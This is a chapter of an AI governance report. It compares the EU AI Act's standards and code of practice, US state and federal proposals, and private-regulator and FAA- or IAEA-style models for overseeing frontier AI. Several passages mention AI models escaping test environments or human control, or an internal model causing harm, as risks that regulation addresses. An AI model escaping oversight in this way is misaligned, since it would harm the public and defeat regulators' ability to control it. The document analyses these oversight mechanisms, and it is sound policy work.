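Another union, Prospect, has taken a less confrontational route. In November, Google agreed to let it recruit in its British offices, where the company has more than 7,000 staff. Meta had signed a similar deal in September covering about 5,000 staff. The Google agreement came just after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces, with fines of up to £500,000 for employers that keep refusing them entry, according to *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026). Prospect hopes to gain a say in how Google introduces AI at work, which is different from deciding what AI the company builds.

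### Content moderators write their own standard

Content moderators watch violent and abusive material so that technology companies can remove it, and other outsourced workers label the data that developers use to train AI models. In April 2025, moderators' unions from countries including Kenya, Ghana, Turkey, Poland and the Philippines formed a global alliance in Nairobi. UNI Global Union, one of the federations that signed the Bangladesh Accord, organised the alliance.

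In June 2025, the alliance published eight safety protocols for technology companies and their contractors. They call for limits on exposure to traumatic material, an end to unrealistic quotas, living wages, the right to organise, and mental health support that continues for at least two years after a worker leaves. The protocols would apply along the whole supply chain, so a moderator in Manila would have the same protection as one in Warsaw. Workers wrote this private safety standard without their employers, and it would protect workers rather than the public.

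The protocols don't have the Accord's binding arbitration, and no large technology company appears to have signed them. Moderators also have far less bargaining power than AI researchers. In 2023, the outsourcing company Sama stopped moderating content for Meta in Nairobi and laid off about 260 people, and Meta moved the work to another contractor. More than 180 moderators sued. In September 2024, a Kenyan appeal court ruled that they could bring their case against Meta in Kenya, although Meta had argued that it wasn't their employer and had no base there.

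Researchers could use their bargaining power to help the moderators. A recognised union at Google DeepMind, for instance, could ask Google to require the protocols in its contracts with outsourcing companies. This would cost Google little compared with giving up a Pentagon contract, so Google would be more likely to agree to it.

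## The EU AI Act and other ways of combining law with private standards

The content moderators' protocols bind only companies that agree to them, but in the European Union a committee of engineers can write a standard that changes the legal position of companies that had no part in it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets broad requirements and leaves most of the technical detail to standards bodies and a voluntary code. The United States has no comparable federal law, but several states now require the kind of safety frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. The main disagreement is over how much regulatory work governments should hand to private bodies.

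### How a standard gains legal effect

The AI Act has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies that sell this software in the EU must, among other things, manage its risks, keep logs and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, though the Act doesn't define that level.

A harmonised standard can fill that gap. The European Commission requests one from the European standards bodies, whose experts draft it. National standards bodies vote on the draft, and the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement, so an official who thinks otherwise has to prove it. The Lisbon company can still ignore the standard, but it then has to show for itself that its product complies.

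Developers of some biometric systems, such as face recognition, can also assess their own products if they fully apply the harmonised standards. Otherwise, they must hire an officially approved assessor. If the standards bodies refuse to write a standard or write an inadequate one, the Commission can write its own specifications with the same legal effect.

### Late standards and a later law

In May 2023, while legislators were still negotiating the Act, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by 30 April 2025. CEN writes European standards for most industries, and CENELEC writes them for electrical engineering. The request covered ten subjects: risk management, data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

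In October 2026, EN 18286 on quality management became the first standard to gain legal effect, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. It was almost 18 months late and covered only one of the ten subjects.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. Without standards, companies would have had legal duties but no agreed way to meet them, so the Commission proposed a delay. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that legislators postponed the rules for uses such as recruitment until December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. Job applicants ranked by software will therefore wait 16 months longer for the Act's protection.

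In effect, unelected committees set the timetable for a public law. Companies employ many of the experts on such committees and can benefit from a delay, whether or not anyone worked slowly on purpose. The public also has trouble seeing what the committees do. In 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that people should have free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but the ruling applies to finished texts. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting more open, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

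### The code for general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, took effect in August 2025, long before any standard could be ready. As a stopgap, the Act provides for a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The experts began in September 2024 and published the final text in July 2025. An ISO standard usually takes at least about twice as long.

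The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must write a safety framework, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists reporting deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

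The code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. The second exception is a little worrying, since a developer could avoid outside evaluation by not searching thoroughly.

Developers must also decide who inside the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four jobs: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is effective. This could help prevent a repeat of Peach Bottom, where nobody at head office appeared to face consequences.

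Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025.

Companies that refuse to sign the code, such as Meta, still have to meet the Act's requirements and show the AI Office how they do so. Signatories don't get the legal presumption of compliance that comes with following a harmonised standard, but the AI Office mainly checks whether they are following the code.

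The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026, when the Commission and national authorities began enforcing much of the Act, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). It can demand documents, test a model itself and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to take a model off the European market.

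The last power is probably the most important. In the earlier example of a model that failed a safety test, the developer earned $600 million a month and needed three months to fix the problem. Waiting would cost it $1.8 billion, while the maximum fine would be about $216 million, so a developer that thought only about the fine would release the model.

It is too early to judge how firmly the AI Office will use these powers. The Act applies mainly to models that a company puts on the European market, so an internal research model like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in may fall outside it.

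### Washington and the states

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, according to CSIS, and Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett talked about releasing them only once "they've been proven safe". The executive order that followed in June was much weaker. It lets companies give the government early access to their models but doesn't require them to.

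The government soon showed that it could act without a new law. On 12 June, it used export controls to bar anyone but US citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Anthropic withdrew both, presumably because it couldn't check every user's citizenship. Axios reported that officials also intervened over OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that summer.

These interventions came faster than any standards body could have acted, but export controls are a poor tool for making a model safe. On paper, they barred a British hospital from using Mythos but not an American criminal. Because Anthropic had to negotiate the models' return case by case, the negotiations didn't show other developers what they would have to do.

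US states have moved more slowly and predictably. California and New York passed frontier AI laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. CSIS finds that these laws share four requirements with the EU's code and the Seoul commitments: companies must have a safety framework, publish it, assess risks and reduce them. CSIS attributes this less to Europe's influence than to the same companies and experts taking part in all of these efforts. For example, Yoshua Bengio supported an earlier California bill and then led a working group on the EU code.

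The laws still differ in important ways:

- **Models covered.** California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and apply their full requirements only to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. In May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put three models above the American threshold and about 18 above the European one.
- **Harms.** The American laws concentrate on large disasters, while the EU's code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.
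- **Outside checks.** Illinois requires independent evaluation. California and New York dropped similar requirements while their bills were going through.

California's law also covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from that use.

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order in December 2025 set up a task force to challenge their laws in court and threatened some of their federal funding. Congress could settle whether states may regulate AI by passing a national law, but it hadn't passed one by early December 2026.

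Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

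### The case for private standards

Mueller and Yoo (2025) argue in *Taking Standards Seriously* that private standards are the best realistic way to govern AI. They say critics often compare real standards bodies with an imaginary regulator that is expert, quick and democratic, when real regulators have serious weaknesses too.

One weakness is that legislators have to guess how technology will develop. The EU spent more than a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would have a particular use, then had to rewrite it when ChatGPT turned out to have thousands of uses. Governments also struggle to hire experts because private employers have offered new AI PhDs as much as $800,000 a year.

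Private standards can compete with each other. Many people expected Bluetooth to become the main way of connecting devices to a home network, but people chose Wi-Fi because it had better range and speed. A government that had required Bluetooth would have been stuck with it for years.

Mueller and Yoo admit that companies have less reason to adopt a standard that costs money and brings no immediate reward, such as one on algorithmic bias, and that companies might move to the most lenient standards body. But they think fear of lawsuits, public anger and harsher regulation would restrain companies. The government would enforce companies' promises, police anticompetitive behaviour and step in if standards failed.

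Wi-Fi is a weak precedent for AI safety standards because Wi-Fi devices need a shared standard to connect, while an AI model works without a safety standard. Public anger may not be enough to make companies improve either. American chemical makers faced a lot of anger after Bhopal, yet members of the industry's Responsible Care program cut pollution no faster than other firms. The threat of regulation works only if the government is willing to regulate, and the Trump administration mostly hasn't been.

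The EU's experience also undermines their claim about speed. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards more than a year before the Act became law, and the legislators still finished first. Mueller and Yoo could reply that the Commission asked too early. They describe how ISO planned an elaborate set of network standards in the 1980s, which lost to the internet's simpler protocols, which engineers had already tested on working networks. This is a good reason for standards bodies to wait until they know what works, and also a reason not to delay the law until they finish.

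Some of the reforms Mueller and Yoo propose would help no matter who ends up in charge. They suggest requiring consensus within each group of committee members, so that companies couldn't pass a standard over the objections of everyone else. Without such a rule, the other members can usually outvote campaign groups that hold 15 per cent of the seats. Mueller and Yoo also complain that ISO/IEC 42001 costs 199 Swiss francs, which is a lot for a document that is supposed to guide the public.

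### Ball's licensed regulators

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) shares much of this distrust of regulators but proposes giving developers a legal reward for accepting oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies that have technical expertise and are independent of the industry. Developers could choose any of these bodies or none. Each body would write its own standards and annually audit the developers that chose it.

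Certification would protect a developer from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when somebody misuses its model. If a swindler used a certified model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the pensioner could sue the swindler but not the developer. Ball compares this to phone fraud, where victims can't sue the phone company. He also points out that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims.

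The protection wouldn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose own internal model escaped and harmed someone. Hugging Face could therefore still sue over a break-in like the one in July. Ball also wants the private bodies to oversee whole companies instead of individual models, which would let them inspect internal research.

Developers might all choose the most lenient body. Ball's main safeguard is that the commission can revoke a negligent body's licence, and every developer that body certified then loses its legal protection. A careful company would avoid a lax body because it could lose its own protection through another client's carelessness.

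Suppose the shield is worth $100 million a year to a developer, and a lenient body would save it $10 million a year in compliance costs. If the developer would go without the shield for a year after the body lost its licence, the lenient body is the better deal as long as the chance of that happening is below 10 per cent a year. The commission would have to revoke licences fairly readily to make a stricter body the better choice. It might hesitate if the largest developers all used the same body, because revoking that body's licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument, and it is probably too blunt to use on its own.

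Ball's safe harbour would also weaken the pressure that liability law puts on developers to prevent harm to outsiders. As a compromise, he suggests limiting full protection to smaller incidents, such as those causing less than $500 million in damage. That seems wise, because customers and insurers give developers the least reason to prevent the largest disasters.

The reward would attract some developers more than others. Companies that release open models would gain a lot, since they can't monitor or stop misuse. Foreign developers that American courts can't easily reach would gain very little.

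### Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets

Ball took much of his idea from *Regulatory Markets* (2023) by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, developers would have to hire a licensed private regulator, though they could choose which one and switch later. The government would set the required outcomes, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest way to achieve them.

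This solves Ball's problem with unwilling companies but depends on the government being able to measure the outcomes. It can count data leaks or how often models get out of test environments. Catastrophes are much harder to measure. Suppose the target is no more than one disaster per 1,000 years of a developer's operation, and a private regulator is so lax that each of its clients has one every 100 years on average. If it oversees ten developers, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of them will have a disaster in its first decade. The government would have to judge the regulator on near misses and test results, so officials would need a good deal of technical knowledge after all.

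### An FAA for AI

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposes regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft designs in the United States. An independent tester would have to examine every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risks were unacceptable.

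Amodei says he at first supported only transparency laws because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed the important ones. He thinks Mythos changed that. He would limit the government's power to the four dangers and add protections against political favouritism, which would have helped Anthropic in June.

This system is less purely public than its name suggests. The testers could be government staff or, as Hadfield and Clark propose, private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The real FAA also lets approved employees of Boeing and other manufacturers do much of its certification work. Congressional investigators criticised this arrangement after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. A licensing agency can therefore have nearly the same conflict of interest as a private standards body. Unlike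 a private body, the FAA could ground the plane, although it did so two days after China did.

### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. According to Axios, his version would be a US-led forum that certifies countries, companies and safety standards. Countries that refused to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

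That would let it punish violators, which the real IAEA can't do. The IAEA can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. Losing access to American models wouldn't worry a country that had good models of its own, though. China has them, and is unlikely to let a forum led by the United States certify its companies. Inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who can count fuel rods, because a model's weights can be copied onto another computer.

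Other governments have asked for an arrangement that depends less on the US government. In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission issued a joint statement calling for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when AI crossed certain capability thresholds.

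A 21st country had joined by the next day, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). Without the United States and China, an institution would have no direct authority over the countries where developers build most leading models. Earlier that month, the G20 countries had backed an American-led approach that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*, 2026). Some governments, including Germany's and Canada's, supported both the call and this approach. The two are compatible if the new institution only coordinates national regulators, but then it would be much weaker than the IAEA.

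Countries are at least still talking about how to govern AI. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026) describes the first global dialogue on the subject, held in Geneva over the summer, to which all 193 UN members were invited. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also wants to broker a global agreement when his country chairs the G20.

### Private and state rules compared

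| | Voluntary standards | Ball's private bodies | Hadfield and Clark's regulators | FAA-style agency | IAEA-style body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks to years | Needs a law, then quick to update | Needs a law, then quick to update | Needs a law, and updates may be slow | Needs agreement between states |
| Expertise | High, mostly from companies | High if pay is competitive | High if pay is competitive | Limited by public pay, unless it uses private testers | Depends on what states and companies share |
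| Unwilling companies | Exempt | Exempt, but without the legal shield | Covered | Covered | Covered if their country joins |
| Strongest sanction | Lost business or membership | Loss of the legal shield | Loss of permission to operate | A blocked release | Loss of access to models and markets |
| Accountable to | Members | A government commission | The government | Legislators and courts | Member states |
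| Reach abroad | Anyone can adopt them | Mainly firms that fear American lawsuits | Firms selling in that country | Firms selling in that country | Member states |

Private bodies' clearest advantage is expertise, while their advantage in speed is less certain. A few developers can agree on a test in weeks, but a body that consults widely can take as long as a legislature, as CEN and CENELEC did. The EU's code was a reasonable compromise. Independent experts wrote it in under a year with help from companies, and a public authority approved it and now enforces the law behind it.

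The state has a decisive advantage over a private standards authority in dealing with unwilling companies and in imposing sanctions. Meta could refuse to join such an authority and would then have no obligations to it, but it has to obey the AI Act. Only a government can keep a dangerous model off the market when its developer would lose more than a billion dollars by waiting.

Governments are in principle more accountable than private bodies, because voters can remove them and courts can overrule them, but in practice their accountability depends on how they act. The EU published its code and the law behind it, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate with officials in June without knowing what would satisfy them. A private body with published standards and a right of appeal would have treated the company more fairly than those officials did. But people harmed by a model usually cannot vote in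 a private body or remove its leaders.

It therefore makes sense for experts outside government to write the tests and keep them up to date, and for a law to specify which companies must take them and what happens when a model fails. The government also needs enough experts of its own to notice when a test is too easy. Otherwise, it could make a weak private standard compulsory, giving that standard more authority than it deserves.

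Private standards help governments most outside their own borders. Two countries that don't trust each other's regulators may still accept the same technical test. This isn't guaranteed, since governments also compete to control standards bodies. Mueller and Yoo cite a report that Chinese companies' representatives had to prove they had voted for a Huawei candidate in a telecoms standards body's election.

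The pledge that Macron arranged in Paris in November offers a way to combine law with private standards. Its signatories committed to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", with independent evaluation, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The official list has nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies. If authorities in those three countries recognised the same private standard, a developer could satisfy all three with one audit, and each country could still punish a developer that failed it. Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign, but the three countries could still put pressure on them by making the standard a condition of selling there, without waiting for the American or Chinese government to act.
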